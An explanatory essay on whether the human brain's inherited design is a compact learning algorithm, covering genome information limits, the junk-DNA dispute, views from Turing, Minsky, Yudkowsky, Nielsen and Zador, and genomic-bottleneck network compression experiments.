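# Is the human brain a small learning algorithm, and what would that say about the complexity of AI?

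## What the claim says and the terms it needs

The human brain contains tens of billions of nerve cells and, by the usual estimate, about a hundred trillion connections between them. Some researchers in neuroscience and computer science think these numbers are a poor guide to how complicated the brain's design is. They think a person inherits a compact learning program that fills the brain with knowledge from the senses over years of life. Their opponents argue that evolution supplies much more, including specialised circuits, drives, and expectations about the world. The dispute matters for artificial intelligence because engineers would have much less to write for a compact program than for a copy of an adult mind.

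In machine learning, a short program can produce a much larger network. *nanoGPT*, a public code repository by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, has a training loop and a model definition of about 300 lines each. Running these two files on one machine with eight graphics processors reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, in about four days. The files take up about 24 kilobytes, assuming forty characters a line. The trained network has 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and takes up nearly 500 megabytes at four bytes a parameter, about twenty thousand times as much as the files. The difference comes from the training text, a collection of web pages far larger than the network.

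Six hundred lines slightly understates the program's length, because the files rely on PyTorch, a large software library, for the calculus and the arithmetic. Karpathy (2026), in *microgpt*, wrote out the whole procedure without PyTorch in 200 lines of plain Python and described everything beyond them as "just efficiency". That description takes in a very large difference in scale. The network that microgpt trains has 4,192 parameters and can do little more than make up plausible first names, while *microgpt demystifying llms* gives hundreds of billions of parameters for ChatGPT. A useful program needs more lines, but it can still be fairly short. Simon Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, describes another of Karpathy's projects, in which about 8,000 lines cover training, running the model and a web page to talk to it. With about $100 of rented computing, that code produces a model that can hold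 a conversation.

In the claim about the brain, the genes correspond to the few hundred lines of code, a lifetime of sensation to the training text, and the adult's connections to the trained parameters. Nobody in the dispute thinks the adult brain is small.

### Terms

An algorithm is an exact set of instructions. Ben Goertzel, in *Structure of Intelligence* (1993), defines instructions as exact if some computer can follow them. The other terms mostly distinguish what a learning system has before experience from what it has afterwards.

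- Learning algorithm: the fixed rules by which a system changes itself in response to experience. The main rule in nanoGPT shifts every parameter a little in the direction that would have made the last predictions less wrong.
- Learned content: what the system holds after learning. A trained network's parameters are an example, and so is an adult's memory of the way home.
- Architecture: the wiring plan that exists before learning starts, such as the twelve layers of the smallest GPT-2, each of which takes its input from the layer below.
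- Prior, or inductive bias: whatever makes a learner favour some hypotheses over others before it sees data. A network that applies one small filter to every patch of a picture leans from the start towards the hypothesis that a cat looks the same in the left corner as in the right.
- Teaching signal: a reward, an error or another signal that determines what a learner learns. For a language model in training it is the gap between the model's prediction and the word that actually came next.
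- Description length: the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a thing, relative to a stated machine that runs the program. A million alternating ones and zeros have a very short description ("print 10 half a million times"). A million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than a million bits.

The phrase "relative to a stated machine" matters because a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. *K*<sub>M</sub>(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that makes machine *M* print *x*. On a computer with PyTorch already installed, 600 lines are enough to specify GPT-2's training procedure, but on a bare processor the program must also include the library and the Python interpreter. Moving from one general-purpose machine to another changes the length by at most the size of a program that lets the second imitate the first, but that program can be longer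 than the one being measured. Genes raise the same difficulty, because a living cell reads them and a count of DNA letters leaves the cell out.

Description length also doesn't measure running time. The 600 lines are just as short whether training takes four days or four thousand years, so a proof that a short program for intelligence exists would not show whether running it is practical.

### The parts of the brain

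A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out electrical pulses. It passes its signals on at synapses, junctions whose strength can change with experience, and most neuroscientists look for learned content there. The often-quoted figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. Alain Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four male brains and calculated that, with so small a sample, the average for men could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. From a second study, of five elderly women, he calculated a range of 61 to 73 billion, and he found no clear explanation for the gap. Estimates of the number of synapses are even rougher. *On human nanoscale synaptome* gets a total by multiplying the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, then halving the result to count each junction once. By that formula, a brain with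 86 billion neurons and a hundred trillion synapses would have about 2,300 synapses per neuron. The argument about the brain's design does not depend on a factor of two in either number.

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain and is involved in perception, language, planning and voluntary movement. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, reports that it has 16 billion neurons, though the three studies it compares have averages of 10, 17 and 21 billion. The striatum, a group of cell clusters beneath the cortex, helps to select actions and learn from reward. The cerebellum sits at the back of the head, below the cortex, and is best known for tuning movement. It is small but very densely packed with neurons. *Small but Mighty*, a paper on misunderstandings about the cerebellum, puts the number at over 50 billion, more than half of the brain's total. The brainstem joins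 the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing, swallowing and many reflexes. The hypothalamus, just above the brainstem, is about the size of an almond and regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and hormones.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that would work like brains, writes in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026) that the cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the human brain by volume and the cerebellum about 10%. He counts the hippocampus and part of the amygdala (structures involved in memory and emotion) as cortex. The remaining 10% includes the brainstem and hypothalamus. Byrnes thinks that, roughly speaking, the large parts must learn before they are useful, while the small parts work from birth.

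### Four claims under one name

Someone who calls the brain a small learning algorithm may mean any of these:

- (a) The inherited design is small in bits.
- (b) One algorithm serves many functions, such as seeing, hearing and planning.
- (c) People learn most of their adult abilities within their own lifetimes.
- (d) People could understand the design and write it down.

Each of these claims can be true while another is false, but they are easy to confuse. For example, evidence for lifelong learning can be mistaken for evidence for a short genetic program.

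Byrnes gives the example of a cortex with 50,000 parts, each with a wildly different learning rule. Every part would still start out useless to the animal and become useful through experience, so claim (c) could hold in full even if claim (b), one algorithm for many functions, was completely false. Byrnes himself thinks that the cortex runs more or less one algorithm. A cortex with 50,000 rules might also need a large design. If each rule took a kilobyte to state, all of them would take fifty megabytes, about two thousand times the length of nanoGPT's two files.

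The same example shows why learning from scratch, Byrnes's term for learning by a brain part that starts out useless in this way, differs from the old idea of the mind as a blank slate. A part that begins with no useful output still has inborn rules for changing its connections, an inborn wiring plan, and inborn settings such as how fast each area learns. These may be simple or enormously complicated. The cortex could even use a single learning rule throughout, as (b) requires, while also inheriting a very long list of which area connects to which and how fast each one learns. One algorithm would then serve many functions, but the design as a whole would still be large.

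A small design need not involve learning either. A chess program that contains only the rules of the game and searches every possible continuation takes a few pages of code. Given enough time it would play perfectly, and it would learn nothing along the way. (The time in question exceeds anything that a physical computer could supply, which is the point about running costs again.)

A short program may still be too hard for people to find. A program of 1,000 bits would fit in 125 characters of text, less than two lines. But there are 2<sup>1000</sup> strings of that length, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros, and a search that tried them one by one would never reach the right one. Whether people can find a short program depends on whether they have something to guide them, such as partial successes or a working example to copy. People can also understand very long designs as a group. The Linux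 kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, runs to tens of millions of lines, and programmers maintain it without any one of them having read it all.

Michael Nielsen (2015), in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, takes roughly this position on the brain. He guesses that the genetic instructions that distinguish human brains from chimpanzee brains would fill about thirty King James Bibles, and he thinks a group of specialists could still collectively understand them. He favours searching for a simple algorithm, mainly because optimism makes for productive research, but he doubts that anyone will ever find a program of up to a thousand lines that implements human-level intelligence. So someone who believes in simple principles can accept (d) and reject the strictest form of (a). Since "small" can mean a thousand lines of code or thirty Bibles' worth of instructions,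 a claim that doesn't specify a size is very hard to test.

### Turing's child and Minsky's society

Alan Turing gave the classic statement of the idea of a small learning program in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He came to it by estimating the work needed to program a machine that could pass for a person in a typed conversation, a test he called the imitation game. He thought that about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits of storage would be enough, half of what he took the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to contain. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would need fifty years to fill the storage (1,000 × 60 × 365 × 50 is about 10<sup>9</sup>), provided they threw nothing away.

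Turing suggested a quicker method, which was to program a child's mind and then teach it. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." The programmer would build a child machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution, because a person who can trace a weakness to its cause can often think of a change that would fix it.

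Part of the teaching would work by reward and punishment. The machine would tend to repeat whatever came just before a reward and avoid whatever came just before a punishment. If the teacher had no other way to communicate, the information reaching the pupil could not exceed the number of rewards and punishments, and a child would need many punishments to learn a poem. Turing therefore wanted the teacher to be able to give instructions in a language as well. He also asked how learning can change a machine's rules if fixed rules govern everything it does. He answered that learning changes only lesser, more temporary rules, which is the distinction between a learning algorithm and the content it learns. He offered the United States Constitution as a parallel.

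Turing held only some of the four claims. He relied mostly on learning within a lifetime, as in (c). He hoped that the child's brain has so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program, which links (a) with (d). He did not say whether one algorithm would serve every function. He also left open how much to build in, and allowed that the machine might start with a complete system of logical inference. He had no measurement of what a child inherits, and neither did anyone else in 1950, three years before the discovery of the structure of DNA.

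Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, took the opposite view in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He described the mind as a large society of agents, which are processes that are each simple but very different from one another. He came to this view partly through work with Seymour Papert on a robot that stacked blocks. No single method of seeing worked well for the robot, and it also needed knowledge of which objects to expect. Minsky wrote that "there is no trick" that makes people intelligent, and that intelligence comes from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle". In his account, a person switches to another method when one fails, and so many are available that very little depends on any one of them.

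Minsky's list of the sources of this diversity includes several "instinctive" protominds and machinery that survives from fish, amphibians and reptiles, all of which a person inherits. It also includes the many ways that an individual learns to reach a goal, and the methods passed down through language and culture. A single learning algorithm could in principle produce this learned content, so it is not evidence against a small inherited design.

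Minsky opposes the claim more directly in his essay *Minds Are Simply What Brains Do*, where he compares the brain to perhaps a hundred different sorts of computers, joined by thousands of specialised bundles of connections. If the hundred sorts work on different principles, (b) is false for the brain as a whole. Nielsen is not convinced. He grants that the brain has many regions with different structures and functions, but notes that one law of gravitation accounts for the very different motions of comets, planets and stars. The analogy shows that Minsky's conclusion does not follow from the anatomy alone, but it gives no reason to think that the brain's regions share a common principle.

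Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the few people then trying to build general AI, took Minsky's side in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). He wrote that intelligence is "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He described it as a system of interdependent parts, each with its own internal job, and compared it to the human body, which stops working without a heart rather than becoming slightly less efficient. He accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope of discovering a single simple process that explains everything about intelligence. He did not think an AI had to copy the human design, and he expected a first version to be primitive, but even a primitive mind in his sense would need many of the right subsystems working together.

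He had two reasons for this. The first was that AI projects up to 2002 had each pursued a single idea and fallen short. Large language models have weakened this reason, because a single training procedure, given enough text and computing power, now produces systems that converse, translate and write programs. The second came from the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who argue that evolution has no particular tendency to build organisms on simple, general principles and adds whatever helps at the time to what is already there. Their argument doesn't depend on AI's record, and it suggests a long inherited design, though no longer than the genome can hold.

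## How much information the genome can give the brain

Any brain design a person inherits has to fit inside a fertilised egg. The egg's main store of instructions is DNA, a long molecule built from four kinds of chemical unit, written as the letters A, C, G and T. Biologists have counted the letters, so simple arithmetic gives an upper limit on the information DNA can hold. That limit helps test claim (a), that the inherited design is small in bits.

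One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each pair counts as a single letter because one half determines the other, and there are four possible letters, so each pair takes two bits. One copy therefore takes about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes, a little more than fits on a compact disc. A person has two copies, one from each parent, but the second adds very little information. The blog post *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* puts the difference between one person's genome and a standard reference genome at about 4 megabytes.

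A list of the brain's connections would be far longer than the genome. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits. A list that went through the neurons in order and named the target of every synapse would need 36 bits for each of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses. That comes to 3.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or 450 terabytes, about 600,000 times the size of the raw genome, and it leaves out how strong each synapse is. Nielsen, in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, allows ten numbers for each connection and gets about 70 quadrillion bits, nearly twenty times as many. The list could be shortened, because most synapses join neurons that lie close together. If every target lay among the nearest million neurons, 20 bits would identify it, but the list would still fill 250 terabytes.

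Neuroscientists call this gap the genomic bottleneck, and nobody in the dispute doubts that it exists. The argument from the gap to a simple brain goes roughly like this:

1. Nearly all the instructions that a person inherits are in the DNA.
2. Most of the DNA does nothing that matters to the body.
3. Only part of the remainder concerns the brain.
4. A design small enough to fit in that part is one that people could understand and rebuild.

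Steps 1 to 3 lead to claim (a). Step 4 goes from (a) to claim (d), that people could understand the design and write it down, and this step needs a separate argument.

### How much of the genome does anything

Less than 2% of human DNA codes for proteins. Some of the rest turns genes on and off, but biologists disagree about how much. In 2012 ENCODE, a consortium that maps biochemical activity along the genome, announced that about 80% of human DNA has a function. The consortium counted a stretch of DNA as functional if, in at least one type of cell, it was copied into RNA, had a protein attached to it, or showed one of several other chemical signs of activity.

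Dan Graur and colleagues objected in 2013 that cells do a lot to their DNA that makes no difference to the animal, and wanted evidence from natural selection instead. If a stretch of DNA matters, mutations in it tend to do harm, so animals that carry them leave fewer offspring and the stretch changes more slowly over evolutionary time than its surroundings. *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* uses the estimate in Graur's paper that, by this test, a further 3 to 13% of the genome is functional on top of the protein-coding DNA. It concludes that at most 10 to 15% is functional, or 75 to 115 megabytes. Chris Rands and colleagues (2014) compared the human genome with those of other mammals, looked for stretches where insertions and deletions have survived unusually rarely, and estimated that about 8.2% of the genome is functional, or 64 of its 775 megabytes.

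The mutation rate also makes it hard to believe that 80% of the genome is functional, at least if "functional" means that the exact letters matter. A child is born with roughly 70 new mutations. If 80% of the genome were functional, about 56 of them would fall in functional DNA, compared with about six if the figure were 8%. With 56, selection would have to remove an implausible number of damaged genomes in every generation.

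Some evidence also comes from removing DNA. Eliezer Yudkowsky used the argument from the genome in a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, and a reader's comment under the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* describes an experiment in which researchers removed long stretches of supposed junk DNA from mice. The mice showed no visible effects. In more than a hundred comparisons of gene activity, the researchers found two differences, fewer than chance alone would usually produce at the threshold they used. However, laboratory mice live in sheltered conditions, so the test could easily have missed a small disadvantage that matters over thousands of generations in the wild.

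Testing for selection can also miss DNA that matters. In 2012 Chris Hallquist criticised Yudkowsky's argument in *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, and a reader there described a stretch of DNA that zebrafish need to develop normally. Its letters have changed almost as freely as those of junk DNA since the fish and human lineages split. Yet when researchers replaced it with the human version, the fish did not have the defect that deleting it causes. So the share of the genome's letters that do something may be higher than 8%.

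But a count of letters overstates the information in them. If two very different sequences do the same job, most of the letters in either one could have been different, and it takes fewer bits to specify any sequence that works than to specify a particular one. Spacers are an extreme case. Suppose two stretches of DNA must be 10,000 letters apart to work together, but the letters between them can be anything. Writing out the spacer takes 20,000 bits, while an instruction to leave a gap of 10,000 letters takes about 14 bits for the number and a few more for the instruction.

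The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, however the dispute over junk DNA is settled. If the 80% of the genome that ENCODE called functional were all real information, the list would be about 700,000 times as long as the instructions. If only 8% were, it would be about seven million times as long. The dispute matters much more for estimating the length of the design itself, which would be 620 megabytes at 80% and 64 megabytes at 8%.

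### How much of it is for the brain

No one has measured the brain's share of the functional DNA, and it isn't clear what such a measurement would count. Most protein-coding genes are active somewhere in the brain, and most of those are active in other organs too. A gene that helps every cell burn sugar is necessary for thinking but is hardly part of a design for it. It is safest to assign all the functional DNA to the brain and treat 64 megabytes as an upper limit. The two best-known estimates of the brain's design rely on guesses to get below that limit.

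Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his forecasts about AI, estimates how much useful information the genome contains in *One Half an Argument*, his reply on Edge to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. He starts with 800 million bytes and removes redundancies, such as a sequence called Alu that occurs hundreds of thousands of times. This leaves 23 million bytes, which he says is less than Microsoft Word. The figure covers the whole body, since he doesn't separate out the brain.

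Kurzweil's compression figure is a guess, for which he shows no working. The copies of Alu have been picking up different mutations for millions of years, so a program that has to reproduce the genome exactly can't just store one copy and a list of places. It must also record the mutations. Specialised compression programs shrink human DNA by only about a fifth. Getting from 800 million bytes to 23 million requires throwing away most of the sequence on the assumption that it does nothing. That assumption may be largely right, but it is a claim about biology that depends on the evidence on junk DNA. Kurzweil's figure is about a third of what the 8.2% share gives.

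Nielsen asks a narrower question, which is how much inherited information separates a human brain from a chimpanzee's. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at roughly 125 million base pairs, which makes 250 million bits. He assigns half of them to the brain "for the sake of argument" and gets 125 million bits, or about 16 megabytes. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so this equals about 25 million words, the thirty King James Bibles of his comparison. (By the same conversion, 64 megabytes would be about 120 Bibles.)

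He acknowledges that the half is a guess. He also counts every difference as if it mattered. If only 8.2% of the genome is functional, and the differences are scattered evenly, then about 20 million of the 250 million bits fall in functional DNA, and half of that is a little over one megabyte. The true number may be lower, because functional DNA changes more slowly than the rest. But his total also leaves out the bits needed to record where each difference belongs in the genome, which would raise the number.

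Nielsen's least certain step is his reason for looking at chimpanzees at all. He guesses that the most interesting principles of human thought lie in what people don't share with them, and he calls this guess "conventional human chauvinism". Yudkowsky took nearly the opposite view in the debate. He argued that five million years is too short for evolution to build much new machinery, that chimpanzees have almost exactly the same brain areas as people in different sizes, and that human intelligence is a last layer of icing on a cake that was already there. On that view Nielsen's figure measures an upgrade, and somebody who wanted to build a mind from nothing would need the chimpanzee's part as well. (One of Hallquist's readers suggested that the common ancestor may have been cleverer than modern chimpanzees, so that some of the difference is machinery they have lost. Nobody in the discussion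 had evidence for this.)

| Quantity | Size | Least certain step |
|---|---|---|
| Raw genome | 775 MB | none, apart from rounding |
| ENCODE's functional share, 80% | 620 MB | treats any biochemical activity as a function |
| Graur's functional share, 10–15% | 75–115 MB | sets a limit, so the true share may be lower |
| Rands's functional share, 8.2% | 64 MB | misses DNA that works although its letters change freely |
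| Kurzweil's useful information | 23 MB | compression without any working |
| Nielsen's human-chimpanzee brain difference | 16 MB | gives the brain half, and counts every difference |
| List of connections | 450 TB | assumes that the wiring follows no pattern |

### What the cell and the womb add

Kurzweil made the argument again in a talk in August 2010. This time he put the compressed genome at 50 million bytes, attributed half of it to the brain, and equated that half with about a million lines of code. PZ Myers, a developmental biologist, replied on his blog that Kurzweil had misunderstood what a genome is. According to Myers, the genome contains a set of molecular tools and rules for when a cell should use them, not a design for a brain, and the brain takes shape as cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. Someone with only the sequence would have to work out how each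 protein folds, how the proteins affect one another, and how billions of cells behave as a result.

Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain's design from the genome. He used the genome only to set an upper limit on the design's complexity, and he expected engineers to learn the design by studying brains. In his Edge essay, he likewise expects the study of the brain to turn up hundreds of regions, each with its own methods, so he holds claim (a) without claim (b), that one algorithm serves many functions.

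Myers mostly describes what it takes to run the program, which description length doesn't measure. His account is a good reason to doubt that anyone will work out the brain's design from a DNA sequence, but it doesn't change the number of bits in the sequence. Another of his objections could raise the estimate. DNA does nothing without a living cell, inside a mother, to run it, and if the cell holds much of the design, 64 megabytes is an undercount.

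The egg also carries information outside the main genome, and some of it is easy to count. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, have their own DNA of about 16,600 letters, or four kilobytes. Cells also attach chemical marks to DNA that affect which genes are active. The best-studied kind can occur at about 28 million places in the genome, so even if each place held a full bit, the total would be 3.5 megabytes. An embryo erases most of these marks soon after fertilisation. The information in the egg's proteins is harder to measure because their arrangement matters as well as their identity, but the mother's cells made them by following her genes, which belong to the same species' genome.

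The readers who discussed Hallquist's post argued about the rest using an analogy. To run Windows Vista, a large operating system of the time, on an alien computer, someone would first have to write an emulator, a program that makes the alien machine behave like an ordinary PC. One reader thought this would be a small job compared with writing Vista, so Vista's size would still be a fair guide to the total. Another asked how many bits a mitochondrion is worth, or a Golgi apparatus, which finishes and sorts proteins in a cell. The answer was that animals, plants and fungi all have both. Human cells share their basic machinery with mushroom cells, so whatever that machinery contributes, it is not what makes a brain intelligent. The womb is less widely shared, but it nourishes the liver and kidneys as well as the brain.

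The second reader still disagreed, pointing out that evolution took longer to get from the first life to mitochondria than from mitochondria to intelligence, so the cell may have been harder to evolve. That may well be true, but AI developers don't need to create an equivalent of mitochondria, because computers already have a power supply.

Researchers could in principle test how much the egg contributes by putting the nucleus of one species into the egg of another and seeing which animal grows. The same readers found a case in which researchers had put giant panda nuclei into rabbit eggs and transferred the embryos to a cat. One reader thought this had produced a live birth, but another corrected him and called the results merely promising, so the case is weak evidence about brains.

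The shared machinery can be ignored when explaining what makes a brain different from a liver, but a programmer has no cell to run the genome on and must write in software whatever the cell contributes to thinking. How much that is depends on how much detail inside a neuron matters. If a few equations capture what a neuron computes and how its synapses change, the programmer can leave out nearly all of the cell's chemistry, along with most of the genes that regulate it, and the program could be far shorter than 64 megabytes. If learning depends on the detailed behaviour of hundreds of kinds of protein at each synapse, the programmer has to write out processes that happen in a cell simply because of physics, and the program could be longer. We can't tell which case is true from the length of the genome.

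### Whether few bits mean few insights

In his 2011 version of the argument, Yudkowsky said that the body has about 30,000 genes (biologists now count closer to 20,000 that code for proteins) and 750 megabytes of DNA, at least 90% of which is junk. He concluded that the brain is "simply not a very complicated artifact" compared with Windows Vista, though it uses its complexity far better. He added that the cortex has only 52 major areas on each side. It shocked him that something so simple could be so powerful and so hard to understand, and he took this as a sign that the brain probably embodies many deep mathematical insights into intelligence. This fits his 2002 view that intelligence rests on a complex set of principles.

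He was much less clear about how many ideas are needed to build a mind. In *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* he first spoke of 1,000 insights, then of "about ten more", definitely not a thousand and probably not a hundred. The two numbers might be consistent if the thousand included everything science already knew, but he didn't say so. He reached the smaller number by imagining how many advances as large as Judea Pearl's work on probability and causation would fill the gaps in an encyclopedia of cognitive science, and he admitted that this was closer to intuition than to measurement. He did not use the size of the genome in that estimate.

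Hallquist objected that a compact program need not contain any deep insights. Programmers trying to write an operating system that does most of what Windows does in much less space would reuse code and make each piece do as many jobs as possible. Hallquist thought that many of their tricks would apply only to their own situation and wouldn't help anyone build a more powerful operating system. Evolution may have used similar tricks to fit the brain's design into the genome.

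Several of his readers thought he had picked a bad example. One wrote that making one piece of code do many jobs is how programmers build more powerful and more general systems. Another described a project in which programmers made a system more general by making it shorter. They were rebuilding personal computing from scratch in about 20,000 lines of code, or 400 printed pages, to do roughly the work of Windows, an office suite, a web browser and an email program. The same code drew everything on the screen, from single letters to whole windows, so letting a user turn a window to any angle took only two extra lines. Adding a new programming language typically took one or two hundred. This reader admitted that he had left aside how slowly such a system might run. He also doubted that the lesson holds without limit, because a program needs some minimum of complexity to do anything useful.

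Another reader defended the comparison with Vista, arguing that aggressive compression might shrink Vista to a third of its size, but that a factor of three wouldn't matter because Yudkowsky was comparing orders of magnitude. A more sceptical reader thought Yudkowsky's main mistake was comparing code written by people with code "designed" by evolution. This reader also agreed with Hallquist that Yudkowsky shouldn't have used the brain's complexity to estimate a number of insights.

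Hallquist's critics are right that short code and general code often go together, and their example shows that compression can be a source of insight, but not that it always is. A comment under the transcript points out that a megabyte holding a thousand deep ideas at maximum compression would be much harder to understand than a petabyte of parts descriptions with ten deep ideas among them. The number of bits doesn't determine how many ideas a design contains or how hard they are to find. A team could read a 64-megabyte design and might still not understand it, so step 4 doesn't follow from steps 1 to 3.

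Hallquist also objected that a simple genome doesn't make for a simple brain, because the brain takes in information from its surroundings too. This is true of the adult brain, but several readers answered that it misses the point, because an engineer building an AI needs only the part that learns and can supply the surroundings by giving the machine something like a child's experience. One of them added that a newborn can already learn, despite having had very little input from the world. These replies don't resolve Hanson's reservation about the argument. According to the *AI-Foom Debate Summary*, he thought a core question was how much of a mind's ability comes from its architecture and how much from its content. If most of it comes from content, a small architecture is only a small part of what an AI needs.

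### Why a small genome does not make everything learned

Wiring that follows a rule can have a far shorter description than a list of all its connections, just as a long string of alternating ones and zeros can be described in a few words. Listing the brain's connections would take 450 terabytes, but that figure assumes the wiring has no pattern. So although the genome supplies at most a few hundred megabytes, it doesn't follow that nearly everything in the brain must come from learning.

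A good deal of the wiring in real nervous systems follows rules. Hallquist describes an example from the eye, where a small patch of light receptors excites a particular cell and the surrounding receptors inhibit it, so the cell responds to contrast but only weakly to uniform light. This rule can be stated in one sentence, and each retina repeats it across roughly a million output cells, so the genes don't have to specify each cell individually. The eye's connections to the brain also follow rules. A growing nerve fibre from the eye carries more or less of certain molecules depending on where in the retina it started, and its target area has matching molecules in graded amounts. A few such gradients can guide many fibres to roughly the right places without a separate instruction for each.

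Chance can also fill in connections. Kurzweil points out that the brain's wiring plan includes a great deal of randomness, which self-organisation then refines. It takes little information for a genome to specify "connect to about two thousand nearby cells at random", although a complete list of the resulting connections would be enormous. So the missing terabytes can come from rules, chance or learning, and the calculation can't be used to work out how much comes from each.

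The genome has room for many inborn circuits even without much repetition. If a specialised circuit took one kilobyte to specify, 64 megabytes would hold 64,000 of them. The size of the genome therefore doesn't rule out the large stock of specialised mechanisms that some evolutionary psychologists believe in, so long as each mechanism takes fairly little information to describe.

In 2019, Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, used the bottleneck to argue for more inborn structure. *A critique of pure learning* starts from the observation that many animals act competently soon after birth, before they have had enough experience to learn how. Evolution must have encoded those abilities in the genome. In a very simple animal, the genome could specify every connection. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Identifying one of 302 neurons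 takes 9 bits, so listing the neuron each synapse connects to would take 63,000 bits, or about 8 kilobytes. The worm's genome of 100 million letters could hold about 3,000 copies of that list. In an animal with a large brain, the list would not fit, so the genome can hold only rules for wiring.

Zador thinks this restriction has a benefit. Short rules can't record every incidental detail of the ancestors' surroundings, so they tend to keep what works across many situations. Machine learning has an equivalent called regularisation, in which a programmer limits or penalises a network's complexity so that it can't simply memorise its examples. Zador also argues that training an artificial network accomplishes much of what evolution did for animals, since the network starts with almost none of the working wiring that an animal has from the start. He therefore expects good starting wiring to improve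 AI more than a search for better learning rules alone would.

Zador's argument and the argument for learning start from the same calculation, which shows that the genome is too small to hold a separate, arbitrary instruction for each connection in the brain. Someone who thinks that the cortex learns nearly everything can say that the genome is too small to encode much of what the cortex knows, while Zador can say that evolution has found short rules that build working circuits. The calculation is consistent with both views.

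### Passing a network through a bottleneck

Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and two colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm that engineers can test, and published it in 2024 as *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. It uses two artificial networks. The large one, the p-net (for phenotype, the body that genes produce), does a task such as recognising pictures. The small one, the g-net (for genome), does nothing except produce the connections of the large one. In outline, the method works like this:

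1. Each neuron in the p-net gets a label.
2. The g-net takes the labels of two neurons as its input and returns a number, which becomes the strength of the connection between them.
3. The program repeats this for every pair that the plan allows to connect, until the p-net is complete.
4. The p-net attempts the task, and the program measures its errors.
5. The program works out how each number in the g-net contributed to the errors and adjusts those numbers slightly. It then builds the p-net again and repeats the cycle.

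At the end, a programmer can throw the p-net away and keep only the g-net, which can rebuild it and can be far smaller. Two layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million possible connections between them. Ten bits are enough to label 1,000 neurons, so a g-net could identify any connection with 20 inputs. With 30 neurons in its middle layer, it would have 661 adjustable numbers, about one for every 1,500 connections. But 661 numbers can't produce every possible pattern of a million connections, so the method works only if some of the patterns the g-net can produce are good at the task.

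Shuvaev and his colleagues found that several standard types of network could be compressed by several orders of magnitude in this way. The p-net produced by the g-net could perform nearly as well as a fully trained network before any training of its own. On harder problems, but not simple ones, the compressed networks also adapted better to new tasks and new data, which supports Zador's idea that a bottleneck favours generally useful wiring. The results also show that, at least in small artificial networks, a short description can produce a large circuit that works without any learning of its own.

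Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, tried the method on networks that need memory. Their networks receive a stream of ones and zeros. In the harder of two tasks, the network must report whether the last two digits contain an odd or even number of ones, and do the same for the last three, the last four and so on. In the easier task, it reports whether the newest digit matches the one a given number of steps earlier. The network starts as one module of 20 to 80 neurons, which learns to handle two digits. When its accuracy passes 98%, the program adds an exact copy to handle three digits, then another for four. The internal connections stay frozen in every copy.

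Each module must still be connected to the next. Hamidi and colleagues compared two ways of setting the strengths of these connections. In one, ordinary training adjusted each connection separately. In the other, a g-net with three layers of 16 neurons received the position of the sending neuron, the position of the receiving neuron and the number of the module, and returned the connection's strength. Both methods produced networks that could handle tasks up to 40 digits long. The researchers report that the g-net needed "orders of magnitude fewer" adjustable numbers. By a rough calculation from the sizes they give, a network with 80-neuron modules that handles tasks up to 40 digits long has about 243,000 connections between modules, while the g-net has about 3,000 numbers, a ratio of roughly 80 to 1. The ratio falls for smaller modules, and they acknowledge that the advantage there is limited.

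The g-net also produced far more regular connections than separate training did. The average correlation between the connections of one pair of modules and the next was 0.67 to 0.90, depending on module size, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 for connections trained separately. When the researchers added random noise to the connections, the networks from the g-net lost less performance, particularly those with modules of fewer than 60 neurons. That tolerance would be useful in evolution, because cells don't grow exactly as the genome specifies.

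Neither experiment imitates evolution very closely. A genome improves through mutation and selection, while both studies adjusted the g-net by calculating how each of its numbers affected the error, which gives much more guidance than survival does. Hamidi and colleagues also found that with some random starting values, the g-net took a long time to start improving, whereas ordinary training was much less sensitive to the starting values. Their g-net also supplies only part of the final network, because each module's output connections still have to be trained on examples. In the largest networks, these connections come to about 6,300 numbers, roughly twice as many as the g-net contains.

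## Whether the cortex runs one algorithm throughout

A genome can be much shorter if it encodes one module and instructions to repeat it, as Hamidi and colleagues' program did. In 1978 Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins University, proposed that evolution built the cortex in roughly this way. Two decades earlier he had pushed electrodes straight down through the cortex of cats and found that the neurons along one vertical track tended to respond to the same kind of touch on the same patch of skin. He came to see the cortex as a sheet of thin vertical columns of about a hundred neurons each, with every column processing its input in much the same way. On this view the visual cortex handles sight because its input comes from the eyes, and the motor cortex controls movement because its output goes to the spinal cord.

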